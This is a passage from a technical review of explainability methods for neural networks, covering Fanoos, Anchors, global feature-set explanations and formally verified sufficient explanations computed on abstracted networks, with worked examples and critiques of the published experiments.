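Bayani and Mitsch take the low scores as a good sign, because the scores show that Fanoos changes its wording and doesn't just add or delete phrases. That is fair, but some of the change may be noise. Fanoos cuts boxes partly at random, and Bayani and Mitsch acknowledge that recomputing the boxes can change the description unnecessarily. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to ask the same question twice at the same settings and measure how much the answers overlapped. A user who asks for more detail and gets almost entirely new words may also struggle to relate the second answer to the first.

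### Labels for abstract words

Bayani and Mitsch also tested the wording of Fanoos's answers. They labelled the predicates "more abstract" or "less abstract" by their own intuition, withheld these labels from Fanoos, and counted how often each kind of word appeared in the answers.

| Median change in | CPU, less abstract | CPU, more abstract | Pendulum, less abstract | Pendulum, more abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
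| Mentions of "less abstract" words | +20 | −21.5 | +68.5 | −86 |
| Mentions of "more abstract" words | +3 | −3 | +24 | −20 |
| Distinct "less abstract" words | +2 | −2 | +12 | −14 |
| Distinct "more abstract" words | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1.5 |

Requests for more abstraction reduced the number of both more and less abstract words, but removed many more of the less abstract ones. Bayani and Mitsch conclude that the labels and structural trends together give "solid support" to the idea that Fanoos recovers parts of the human notion of abstractness.

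The counts alone don't justify this, because shortening an answer could produce the same pattern. Suppose an answer uses less abstract words 100 times and more abstract words 20 times. If it shrinks to a fifth of its length and keeps the same mix, it loses 80 of the first kind and 16 of the second. Those losses are close to the pendulum's −86 and −20, but the wording is no more abstract than before.

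The preprint version of the paper reports shares, which separate a change in the mix of words from a change in length. The share of more abstract words moved in the requested direction, but the median change in the share of less abstract words was 0, so only the first result supports the claim. (The two shares can't always have added up to one, or their changes would have mirrored each other.) The conference version leaves out the shares and describes the trends in the labels as "more subtle" than the structural ones.

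After a request for more abstraction in the pendulum experiment, the number of distinct less abstract words fell by a median of 14 and the number of distinct more abstract words by 1.5, but the number of distinct named predicates fell by only 4.5. This gap is puzzlingly large if every predicate has one of the two labels, even though medians of different quantities don't have to add up.

Even with perfect agreement, the labels would reflect the judgement of the two people who built the program. Two categories also can't capture finer differences. For example, "low" and "very low" can't be told apart if both have the same label. Labels from several outsiders would have made a better test, partly because their disagreements would have shown how far people share the notion that the labels are meant to capture.

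### Irrelevant inputs

None of the experiments measured how many irrelevant inputs Fanoos's answers include, but the total volume of the boxes gives a rough idea of how many a more abstract answer adds. The truly relevant inputs stay the same throughout a conversation because the question does. For questions without "usually", the boxes contain all of these inputs both before and after a request. If the boxes grow to fill an extra 16.6% of the input space, as they did at the median for the pendulum, all of the extra space must be irrelevant.

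This is only an estimate, because the experiments also included "usually" questions and merged boxes may overlap slightly. It measures only the difference between two answers, so a large part of the finer answer could be irrelevant too. It also concerns the boxes, while the user reads words that may be true of inputs far outside them. Bayani and Mitsch could have sampled inputs that satisfy an answer's words, run the network on each, and counted how many fit the question. That would have taken little compute for systems this small. Without that count, it is unclear whether a shorter answer is a better summary or just a vaguer one.

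### Whether anyone understands more

The experiments also can't show whether a person understands the controller better after using Fanoos. That would require giving people an explanation and then asking them about the controller.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), published in the same month as the conference version of Fanoos, did this for an agent that moves between rooms on a grid. Participants watched ten of the agent's runs in a training environment. Some then had to identify the same agent's behaviour in a new environment. Their accuracy was 36% if they had seen runs from counterfactual states (ones the agent could have been in but wasn't), 15% with states chosen as critical, and 4% with random states. Others had to predict whether the agent would reach its goal from a new state, with accuracies of 69%, 64% and 63% respectively.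 The groups were small, with 10 people per condition in the first task and 17 to 21 in the second. Still, the type of explanation seems to have mattered a lot for recognising behaviour and very little for predicting success, so relying on a single test of understanding could easily mislead.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared two ways of summarising how several agents divide up their tasks. The baseline showed a separate graph for each agent, while the new method was designed to show how the agents cooperate. Participants used both methods, and on average answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new method and 3.1 with the baseline, in about the same time. In a similar study of Fanoos, people could predict the torque in a given situation, once after reading a 32-line answer and once after reading a 3-line one. They might well predict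 better with the short answer, but the published results don't show whether they would.

### More inputs

Both test systems are small, with five and seven inputs. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, because if Fanoos halves every range k times, a full grid has 2^(kn) boxes for n inputs. With three halvings, seven inputs allow up to 2.1 million boxes, and twenty allow about 10^18. The finest starting setting in the experiments, ε = 0.10, needs four halvings and would allow about 268 million boxes for the seven-input pendulum.

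Discarding large boxes early doesn't prevent this growth along the edge of the relevant region. Suppose a behaviour depends on a single input and occurs whenever that input exceeds 0.3. Every smallest box that spans 0.3 on that input contains both relevant and irrelevant points, so Fanoos has to cut all the way down to it. With each input's range halved three times, n inputs give 8^(n−1) such boxes, which is still exponential in n and comes to 262,144 for seven inputs.

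The pendulum experiments probably did not test this part of the program very hard. After at least half of the requests for more abstraction, the median box filled at least 0.4% of the input space. Half of the boxes are at least as large as the median, so there were at most about 500 boxes in those cases, unless they overlapped. In seven dimensions, a box of that volume spans about 45% of each range on average, which is a coarse description of a chaotic system.

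The method fails at the first step for images. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and cutting each input's range in half once would produce about 10^236 boxes. The published form of Fanoos is therefore suited to controllers and models with a handful of meaningful inputs, which are also the systems for which people can most easily write predicates.

### Later work

The 2022 paper on automatic operator selection extends Fanoos by trying to learn which operator to apply after a user's request. Bayani and Mitsch had already proposed this direction and suggested starting the learning with programs that stand in for users. Their code is public, but no independent group seems to have published a replication or applied Fanoos to a system in everyday use.

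Fanoos explains one use of the network at a time, so for the pendulum it can describe when the torque is high but not whether a series of torques keeps the pole upright. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) extends explanations from single decisions to sequences of decisions, for controllers whose decisions affect the inputs they receive next. Each explanation is a set of input features that provably guarantees the network's decisions. In the paper's evaluation, the new methods were faster than earlier rigorous ones and found smaller explanations.

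## Anchors: searching for short rules by sampling

Fanoos needs a network's weights and becomes too slow beyond a handful of inputs. A search that samples the model's behaviour avoids both problems but gives up the guarantee. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presented such a search for any classifier, including text and image classifiers. The search explains one prediction at a time with an if-then rule, using only the outputs the model gives when run on chosen inputs.

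An anchor is a rule that the input being explained satisfies, and the model almost always makes the same prediction on other inputs that satisfy it. When a neural network classified the review "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor was the presence of both "not" and "bad". The model may also make the same prediction on inputs that don't satisfy the rule. This is the reverse of a Fanoos answer, whose conditions must hold for the behaviour to occur but may not be enough to produce it.

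Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness in LIME, their earlier method, which fits a linear surrogate around one input and reports a weight for each feature. In the "not bad" review, LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader might expect "not" to push other reviews towards a positive prediction too, even those that contain "not good", because LIME doesn't show where its weights stop applying. A rule avoids this problem because anyone can check whether it applies to a given review.

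### Precision, coverage and confidence

Let x be the input, f the model and A a rule, meaning a set of conditions that are all true of x. The method also needs a perturbation distribution D, which generates random variations z of x. Then:

prec(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), for z drawn from the variations that satisfy A

cov(A) = the probability that z satisfies A, for z drawn from all of D

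A is an anchor if prec(A) ≥ τ. Take the loan system from earlier, which approves applicants who have an income and either savings or a guarantor. It has approved someone with an income and savings but no guarantor. If D makes all eight kinds of applicant equally likely, the possible rules score as follows:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (no conditions) | 3/8 | 1 |
| income | 3/4 | 1/2 |
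| savings | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| no guarantor | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| income, savings | 1 | 1/4 |
| income, no guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| savings, no guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| income, savings, no guarantor | 1 | 1/8 |

At τ = 0.95 two rules qualify, and "income, savings" is better because it covers more applicants. At τ = 0.7 "income" is enough.

Nobody can compute the precision exactly for a large model, so Ribeiro and colleagues require only that P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk that the samples are misleading. They look for the rule with the highest coverage among those that meet this condition. They used τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05.

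### Spending queries where they matter

The search starts from the empty rule, which applies to every input. It then forms all the rules with one condition, estimates their precision, keeps the best, and adds another condition to each. Estimating every candidate equally well would waste queries, since many are obviously bad after a few samples.

Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat each round as a bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines with unknown rewards in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and playing it means drawing a variation that satisfies the rule and running the model on it. The reward is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes.

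The bandit procedure, KL-LUCB, keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. At each step it samples the rule with the highest estimated precision and, among the others, the rule with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second rule's upper bound is at most ε above the first rule's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the first rule's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. In the loan example, "no guarantor" would soon rank below "income" and "savings", which would receive most of the remaining queries.

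The winner still has to pass the threshold τ. If τ lies inside its interval, the search keeps sampling until the interval is entirely above or below τ. This can take few samples, since about 59 in a row that agree with the original prediction are good evidence of a precision above 0.95. The real procedure needs somewhat more because it checks its intervals repeatedly. A rule whose true precision is 0.96 would need about a thousand samples to separate it from 0.95.

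A greedy version keeps one rule per round and returns the shortest anchor it finds, which may not have the widest coverage. The final method uses beam search, keeping ten rules per round, with ε = 0.1. Adding a condition can never increase coverage, so once the search has found an anchor, it drops every candidate with lower coverage. It returns the anchor with the highest coverage it found. The risk δ applies to each decision separately, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of candidates.

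The beam can still miss conditions that matter only in combination. Suppose a model answers "yes" when exactly one of two features is true, and 30 other features are irrelevant. All 32 one-condition rules have a precision of 1/2, so the ten that the beam keeps depend on sampling noise. Both relevant features drop out about 47% of the time, and the search can then recover only through a longer rule.

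### Rules from real models

To explain the "not bad" review, the method held those two words fixed and replaced others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones. For tables of data, it held the rule's conditions fixed and took the rest of the row from another record. For a model that predicts income from census data, it found the anchor "US, married, works more than 45 hours" for a prediction of more than $50,000. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again, it found "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, crime not against property" for one prediction of rearrest. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that using this model for bail decisions would be unfair. The rule is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show what the model would predict for a white man with the same record.

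Some anchors exposed strange behaviour. A system that answers questions about pictures replied "dog" when asked what animal was in a photograph. The anchor for this answer was the single word "What", and the system also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

Other anchors were almost useless. One person in the census data had a predicted probability of 0.57 of earning more than $50,000, so nearly any change to the record would change the prediction. The anchor listed nine of the record's twelve attributes. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a rule matching the input exactly is always an anchor, so the search can always return one. This holds only if the conditions fix everything the model uses. With ranges such as "age 29 to 37", two people can satisfy every condition and still get different predictions. That may be one reason the Alan Turing Institute warns, in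 its catalogue entry on the method, that it can fail to find a rule when the required precision is too high.

### Whether the rules help people predict

The first experiments used simulated users on three tabular datasets, with three models for each. A user with an anchor predicted the model's output only when the rule applied, and was right 93.4% to 99.7% of the time. A user who applied LIME's weights to every input was right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. A single anchor covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of the test inputs on average. When LIME users also abstained on uncertain cases, with a cut-off tuned to match the anchors' precision, they covered more inputs than anchor users in five of the nine comparisons. Choosing which anchors to show raised coverage a lot. On the rearrest data, ten well-chosen anchors covered about half of the inputs, although the average anchor covered 4.8%.

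In the human study, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course saw some of a model's predictions and then tried to predict others. They could also say "I don't know". The table shows the results before they saw any explanation and after they saw one. The first number in each cell is the percentage of the students' predictions that were correct, and the second is the percentage of cases in which they made a prediction.

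| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 / 79.6 | 68.3 / 89.2 | 100.0 / 43.1 |
| Rearrest | 83.1 / 63.5 | 98.1 / 55.4 | 97.8 / 24.6 |
| Picture 1 | 61.5 / 39.8 | 57.5 / 71.5 | 93.0 / 31.9 |
| Picture 2 | 68.4 / 30.8 | 76.3 / 54.2 | 98.9 / 27.3 |

Students with anchors were also faster, taking 13 seconds per income prediction compared with 28.5 for LIME, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors. But much of the gain in precision came from answering less often. For the income task, multiplying precision by the share of cases answered gives about 43 correct predictions per 100 cases with anchors and 61 with LIME. The LIME group made about 28 wrong predictions per 100 cases, while the anchor group made none. Anchors seem better if avoiding wrong predictions matters most, and LIME may be better if the user has to predict every case.

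Later evidence was less favourable. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on people and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with tabular data, and their own method helped people predict how the model would respond to a changed input, but they report no clear benefit for anchors. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) lists how accurately Hase and Bansal's participants predicted outputs on new inputs: 70.7% without an explanation, 75.8% with anchors and 81.9% with LIME. The margins of error were 7 to 9 points, so anchors may have helped a little or not at all. People's ratings of an explanation also didn't predict how much it helped them, which makes the preference of the 21 students less persuasive.

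Human studies are slow, and researchers have started to replace the participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can make predictions without using the explanations, so their accuracy may not measure how useful an explanation is.

### How the perturbations shape the rule

An anchor's precision depends on D as well as on the model. In the loan example, suppose 95% of applicants have savings and, independently, half have a guarantor. Only 2.5% of applicants with an income then have neither, so the precision of "income" rises from 0.75 to 0.975. At τ = 0.95, the anchor for the same applicant shrinks from "income, savings" to "income", although the loan system hasn't changed.

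The choice of D can also hide words that a text classifier needs. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, found that the released code for Anchors by default replaces each word outside the rule with a meaningless placeholder, independently and with probability 1/2, instead of using similar words as the original paper describes. The code also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the widest coverage, because coverage can take a lot of computation and requires a collection of documents.

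Suppose a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "great" and "food", and a review contains "great" once and "food" five times. If the rule holds "great" fixed, at least one "food" survives in 31 of 32 variations, so the precision is about 0.97. That makes "great" an anchor by itself, and the explanation omits "food". With four occurrences of "food", the precision would be about 0.94, and the anchor would need both words. Lopardo and colleagues prove that this omission can occur when a word is repeated often enough. LIME avoids it by removing all copies of a word at once.

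Their other results are more reassuring. They proved that a version of Anchors that checks every possible rule never includes a word the classifier ignores. For linear classifiers, it picks the words with the largest positive weights after adjusting for how rare each word is. Their experiments found a similar pattern for neural networks, with the network's sensitivity to a word taking the place of its weight.

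Users usually care about how a rule performs on the inputs they will encounter. Dasgupta and colleagues measure this with sufficiency, which for an anchor is its precision on real inputs rather than generated ones. They also define consistency, the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Sufficiency and consistency can differ because a rule often applies to inputs for which the method would return a different rule.

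On movie reviews, Dasgupta and colleagues estimated a sufficiency of 0.61 and a consistency of 0.54 for anchors, well below the 0.95 that the method aims for. These estimates probably understate how faithful the anchors were, because the estimator assigns a score of 0 to an explanation when there is no other review to check it against. Highlighting the entire review, for example, scored 0, although its true score is 1 by definition.

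The comparison is clearer for a single census record. With τ = 0.5, the rule applied to 7,438 test records, and 95% of them got the same prediction. With τ = 0.95, the rule applied to only 1,690, and 98% did. The higher threshold reduced coverage by over three quarters and raised precision by three percentage points. One of the stricter rule's conditions was on the record's survey weight, roughly the number of people the record represents, which a user would hardly expect to matter for income.

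Dasgupta and colleagues also split the census data into two populations with different proportions of high earners. Of four methods, Anchors had the highest consistency in one population, and SHAP, which also assigns weights to features, had the highest in the other.

### From one prediction to the whole model

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) extends the same idea from single predictions to whole models. It treats several kinds of explanation as one problem of finding the smallest set of features whose score reaches a threshold. For a single prediction, the score is the precision from before, with the chosen features fixed at the input's values. Adding a feature can lower this score. In the loan table, adding "no guarantor" to "income" reduces the precision from 3/4 to 1/2. Greedy deletion can therefore stop even when removing several features at once would leave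 a smaller set that reaches the threshold.

The global score averages the precision over all inputs. It is the probability that a random applicant and a second one who matches the first on the chosen features get the same decision. With no features chosen, this is (3/8)² + (5/8)² ≈ 0.53. With "income" chosen, it is 0.81, because applicants without an income all get the same decision, while two random applicants with an income get the same decision with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625.

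Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers the global score, because splitting a group into smaller groups can't make its members agree less on average. Greedy deletion therefore always ends at a set from which nothing more can be removed, and it runs efficiently for any model when the distribution is a fixed dataset.

Greedy addition has more trouble, because features can be worth more together than apart. In the loan example, knowing about savings adds 0.03 to the score when nothing else is known, 0.06 when income is known, and 0.125 when income and guarantor are both known. Bassan and colleagues show that when features are independent, a feature's contribution never shrinks as the set grows. A search that adds one feature at a time therefore measures each feature's contribution when it is smallest.

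*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) addresses this weakness. The user chooses a number k, and the algorithm looks for the k features with the highest global score. It only needs to query the model, but it assumes that each feature has a limited number of values and that features vary independently.

Their method relies on parities. The parity of a set of yes-or-no features records whether an even or odd number of them are true. If all inputs are equally likely, the correlation between f and a parity is the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. The squares of these correlations, over all possible parities, add up to 1. Koriche and Bounia prove that:

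error(K) = ½ (1 − W(K))

Here error(K) is 1 minus the global score of the feature set K, and W(K) is the sum of the squared correlations for all parities that use only features in K. In the loan example with K = {income}, the empty parity (a constant answer) contributes (1/4)² = 1/16. "Income" agrees with f on seven of eight inputs, so it contributes (7/8 − 1/8)² = 9/16. The error is ½ (1 − 10/16) = 3/16, which matches the score of 0.81. For features with more values or uneven frequencies, similar functions replace the parities.

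Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million parities, so the algorithm doesn't check them individually. It goes through the features in order, splitting the parities into those that use the feature and those that don't. It estimates each group's total squared correlation by running the model on pairs of inputs that differ only in the features considered so far, and discards groups whose total is too small. Because the squares add up to 1, only a few groups can remain at each step. The algorithm then drops features that contribute little to the remaining correlations and checks every set of up to k of the features left.

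With probability at least 1 − δ, the result's error exceeds that of the best set of k features by at most ε. The running time is polynomial in the number of features, in ln(1/δ) and in (ck/ε)^k, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take. It grows slowly with the number of features but very quickly with k.

Koriche and Bounia built test functions on which greedy addition should fail. In one, a single feature is useful by itself, and the others help only when all of them are known. Their algorithm found the right set in all 40 runs, while greedy search stopped after the first feature in nearly all of the harder runs. On hidden parities, their algorithm succeeded in all 130 runs, while greedy search succeeded in only 7 of the 120 runs where the parity used at least two features.

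The difference was much smaller on neural networks trained on nine real datasets. Their algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and greedy search in 211, and greedy search's error was never more than 0.018 above the optimum. For k = 5, their algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes and greedy search took a fraction of a second. Some of the greedy misses probably came from noise, because greedy search often returned different sets in repeated runs and used far fewer queries. More samples might fix those misses with little extra computation, but they wouldn't help with parities.

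The guarantee is weak in the experiments, which set ε = 0.35 when even an empty explanation has an error of at most 0.5. The experiments also used 100 times fewer samples than the proof requires, so the good results are evidence about how the algorithm behaves in practice and don't follow from the theorem.

A global explanation is also harder to use than an anchor. It lists the features that matter but not which values lead to which prediction, so three yes-or-no features leave the reader with eight cases to look up. Even the best three features can be fairly uninformative. For a network that judges finished games of tic-tac-toe, they were the centre square and two corners, but two random boards that matched on all three squares got different predictions 33% of the time.

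Assuming that features are independent brings back the problem of unrealistic perturbations. For a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the best three features were being over 31, having more than two prior offences, and being under 25. Sampling these features independently produces people who are both over 31 and under 25, and the model's predictions for them count towards the score.

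## Explaining a network through smaller networks

An anchor can have exceptions that its samples missed. A verifier can rule these out, at least among inputs close to the one being explained, but a search needs hundreds of proofs and each one takes time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) saves time by finding most of the explanation on a smaller network, built so that the proofs also hold for the original.

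### Sufficient explanations

Let x be an input, such as an image, and let ε be a radius. A set S of features is a sufficient explanation if the network predicts the same class for every input that matches x on S and differs from x by at most ε on each remaining feature. S is minimal if removing any one feature would make it insufficient.

The whole image is always a sufficient explanation, because nothing is left to vary. Greedy deletion starts with all the features in a set S and goes through them in turn, removing each one if a verifier proves that S is still sufficient without it. One pass is enough because removing features later only adds to the inputs that S has to cover, so a counterexample that forced the search to keep a feature remains a counterexample. The search therefore needs one query per feature, or 784 queries for a 28 by 28 pixel image, and each query is an NP-complete problem.

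As in the earlier examples of greedy deletion, the result may not be the smallest possible. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which feature 1 is sufficient by itself, but deletion keeps features 2 and 3 instead if it tests feature 1 first.

### Merging similar neurons

A network with fewer neurons is faster to verify, and many neurons behave alike. *DeepAbstract* (2020) merges two neurons whose values are nearly equal across a dataset. It deletes the incoming weights of one and adds its outgoing weight to that of the other. The smaller network behaves much like the original, but this similarity is not enough for a proof, because a small difference in the scores can change the predicted class.

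Bassan and colleagues bound the error with a construction from Ladner and Althoff's *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023). For each neuron, it computes an interval that contains every value the neuron can take on the inputs in question. It then removes neurons with similar values, such as sigmoid neurons whose output stays near 1, multiplies each one's interval by its outgoing weight, and adds the result to the constant term in the next layer. In an example from *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), three neurons have the intervals [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and their weights to the next neuron are 1, 1 and −5. Removing them adds [−0.55, −0.45] to that neuron's constant.

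Since some constants are now intervals, this abstract network outputs an interval for each class instead of a single score. The original network's scores always lie inside these intervals. Bassan and colleagues call S sufficient for the abstract network if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class. Any such set is also sufficient for the original network, because no allowed input can raise another class's score above the predicted class's score.

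A set of features can be sufficient for the original network but not for the abstract one, so the converse fails. This happens because the removed neurons no longer depend on the input. Each contributes its whole interval whatever values the others take, so the output intervals can be wider than the true ranges, as in the earlier example of over-approximation.

### A worked example

Bassan and colleagues illustrate the method on a toy network with three inputs between 0 and 1, three hidden neurons and two classes. All its weights are positive. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network predicts class 2.

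To test whether features 2 and 3 are a sufficient explanation, fix both at 1 and let feature 1 vary from 0 to 1. The first hidden neuron computes h1 = 2x1 + 2x2 + x3, so it ranges from 3 to 5. The second neuron has the same range, and the third ranges from 6 to 7. The scores are:

class 1 = 2·h1 + h2 + h3, which lies in [15, 22]

class 2 = h1 + h2 + 5·h3 + 10, which lies in [46, 55]

Class 2 always has the higher output, so features 2 and 3 are sufficient. We can now merge the three hidden neurons into one with the interval [3, 7], which covers all their ranges. Their outgoing weights add up to 4 for class 1 and 7 for class 2. The outputs widen to [12, 28] and [31, 59], but they still don't overlap, so we can also prove from the abstract network that the two features are sufficient.

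Next, let feature 2 vary as well, so that only feature 3 is fixed. The merged neuron's interval grows to [1, 7], and the two outputs now overlap. Refinement separates the third neuron, which lies in [5, 7], from the first two, which share the interval [1, 5]. This is enough to complete the proof:

| Features fixed | Network | Class 1 | Class 2 | Proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | [15, 22] | [46, 55] | yes |
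| 2 and 3 | all three neurons merged | [12, 28] | [31, 59] | yes |
| 3 | all three neurons merged | [4, 28] | [17, 59] | no |
| 3 | first two neurons merged | [8, 22] | [37, 55] | yes |

The example simplifies the merging step, and Bassan and colleagues warn that this version isn't sound in general. It fails when outgoing weights have opposite signs. With weights of 1 and −1, neurons with values in [3, 5] and [6, 7] together contribute between −4 and −1, but adding the weights first gives 0. Ladner and Althoff's construction avoids this error by multiplying each neuron's interval by that neuron's weight.

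If feature 3 varies too, the intervals for the original network are [0, 22] and [10, 55]. These overlap, so feature 3 alone looks like a minimal explanation. But class 2 beats class 1 by 10 + 4·h3 − h1, and h1 is at most 5, so this network predicts class 2 for every input and the true minimal explanation is the empty set. The interval test fails to show this because it compares the lowest score of class 2 with the highest score of class 1, although no single input produces both. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that in their own method, too, whether an explanation counts as minimal depends on the verifier.

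### Growing the network

The full algorithm combines greedy deletion with the refinement loop of Clarke and colleagues. It starts with an abstract network that has 10% of the original's neurons and checks whether S would be sufficient without the first feature. If so, it removes the feature. Otherwise, it takes a counterexample from the abstract network and runs it through the original. If the original also changes its prediction, the feature has to stay. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious, so the algorithm undoes some of the merging, which brings the network up to 20%, and checks again. It can repeat this until the network reaches 100%, which is the original network.

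Queries get harder as more features are free to vary. The algorithm therefore starts each new feature at the network size that worked last, since smaller networks would probably fail.

A refined network may merge only neurons that the coarser network had already merged. Its output intervals then lie inside the coarser network's, so a set of features that is sufficient for a small network stays sufficient for every larger one. A feature has to stay in the explanation unless it can be proved unnecessary. Larger networks can make this possible for more features, so the explanation shrinks as the network grows. In Fanoos, by contrast, a coarser analysis usually gave a shorter description.

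Bassan and colleagues prove that the final explanation is the one greedy deletion would find on the original network, given the same feature order. The proof assumes that the verifier eventually settles every query on the original network.

### Sizes and running times

The experiments used three sets of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The MNIST network has seven hidden layers of 200 neurons each. The CIFAR-10 network has two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, the largest with about 4.2 million weights. The GTSRB network is similar but smaller. For colour images, the explanation includes or leaves out whole pixels, not separate colour channels.

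| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels per image | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Mean time, original network only | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Mean time, with abstraction | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time limit for the sizes below | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Mean explanation size, original only | 408.7 | 448.7 | 502.4 |
| Mean explanation size, with abstraction | 204.4 | 308.2 | 230.6 |

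Abstraction cut the running time by 36% to 56%. It also produced smaller explanations, mostly because it was faster. Both methods would end with the same set of pixels if they ran to completion, so the extra pixels in the slower method's explanations are mostly ones it hadn't reached or settled when time ran out. Even with abstraction, explaining one traffic sign took almost three hours on average.

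The saving was largest for traffic signs, where a query took 1.9 seconds on average with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%. For CIFAR-10 these times were 0.35 and 0.93 seconds, so using a smaller network speeds up queries less. On three other CIFAR-10 networks of increasing size, the method saved 29%, 25% and 29% of the time, so the relative saving did not grow with network size.

Bassan and colleagues also tried keeping the abstract network at one size throughout. On MNIST, explanations at the time limit averaged 507 pixels with 10% of the neurons, 286 with 50% and 373 with 90%. Too little could be proved with the smallest network, and the largest was too slow. Growing the network as needed gave an average of 204 pixels, better than any fixed size. On CIFAR-10, though, a fixed 90% did almost as well as growing the network, with 310.6 pixels compared to 308.2.

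The method also works for networks that output a number instead of a class, if predictions count as the same when they are within a chosen distance of the original output. On a network for aircraft navigation, it took 36 seconds per explanation, compared with 8,815 seconds in an earlier study. Abstraction probably accounts for only part of this difference, because the earlier study used different software.

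Bassan and colleagues suggest that the intermediate explanations give users more insight into a prediction, since they show which pixels drop out at each level of abstraction. This seems doubtful, because a pixel drops out early when its irrelevance is easy to prove, and that may depend more on how tight the bounds are than on how the network recognises a sign. For one traffic sign, the red circle around the edge dropped out at the coarsest level.

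### Explanations found by sampling

Bassan and colleagues then checked how often explanations from two sampling-based methods were sufficient. One was Anchors and the other was SIS (short for sufficient input subsets). They used 100 images from each dataset:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS | 22% | 0% | 6% |
| Verified explanations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

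Anchors took about a second or less per image. SIS was much slower, and on MNIST it took 323 seconds, compared with 122 seconds for a verified explanation. The comparison is a little unfair to Anchors, which targets 95% precision on its own perturbations and so allows exceptions. A set can fail this test because of one rare input and still be a good anchor. But the results are a strong reason not to treat an anchor as a guarantee.

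In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by changing only the check used in the search. They studied models that add up the outputs of many small networks, one for each feature. They replaced every verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, then used a verifier to check the final explanations. The verifier could confirm only 31% of them on one credit dataset and 25% on another. The sampled explanations were also shorter, averaging 2.7 features instead of 3.8 on the first dataset and 3.0 instead of 5.6 on the second. When the samples miss a counterexample, the search removes a feature it should have kept, so a sampled explanation can be shorter because it is wrong.

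For the traffic signs, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* also compares explanations with human annotations of where the sign is. About 93% of the pixels in the verified explanations fell inside the annotated area, compared with 60% for Anchors. This makes the verified explanations look more sensible, but it doesn't test their fidelity, because a faithful explanation would have to include the background if the network relied on it.

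### The choice of radius

The size of an explanation depends heavily on ε. For the MNIST network, Bassan and colleagues found:

| Radius ε | Mean explanation size | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 59.4 pixels | 53 s |
| 0.009 | 119.0 pixels | 82 s |
| 0.010 | 153.2 pixels | 95 s |
| 0.012 | 219.5 pixels | 110 s |

Raising the radius by about 70% made the explanations almost four times as large. A larger radius gives a stronger guarantee because it covers more inputs, but fewer pixels can then safely vary. The number of pixels in an explanation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the radius.

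The main experiments used a radius of 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB, but only 0.001 for CIFAR-10 because that network was not very robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart, so no other image that such a file could store would lie within 0.001 of the original. The CIFAR-10 explanations are still correct, but they cover changes too small to appear in stored images.

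A sufficient explanation identifies pixels that keep a prediction stable under small changes, which isn't quite the same as explaining why the network chose that class. If no change within the radius can alter the prediction, the minimal explanation is empty. A network that recognises a stop sign very reliably might therefore get an empty explanation, although it must be using something in the image. Boumazouza and colleagues average their results only over images with non-empty explanations.

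### The order of deletion

Greedy deletion usually tests the least sensitive features first, because they are the most likely to be removable. On MNIST, this order gave explanations of 153 pixels on average, compared with 176 when pixels were ordered by Shapley values, another measure of importance, and 231 when they were tested in their stored order. Boumazouza and colleagues consider this approach circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation should reveal.

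For additive models, handling the features in the right order always leads to the smallest possible explanation. Each feature affects the score separately, so the features' worst effects add up. The algorithm in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* bounds how far each feature could push the score towards the other class and sorts the features by this amount. It can then free those with the smallest effects and fix the rest. Because the features are sorted, the algorithm can use binary search, so the number of queries to the full model grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

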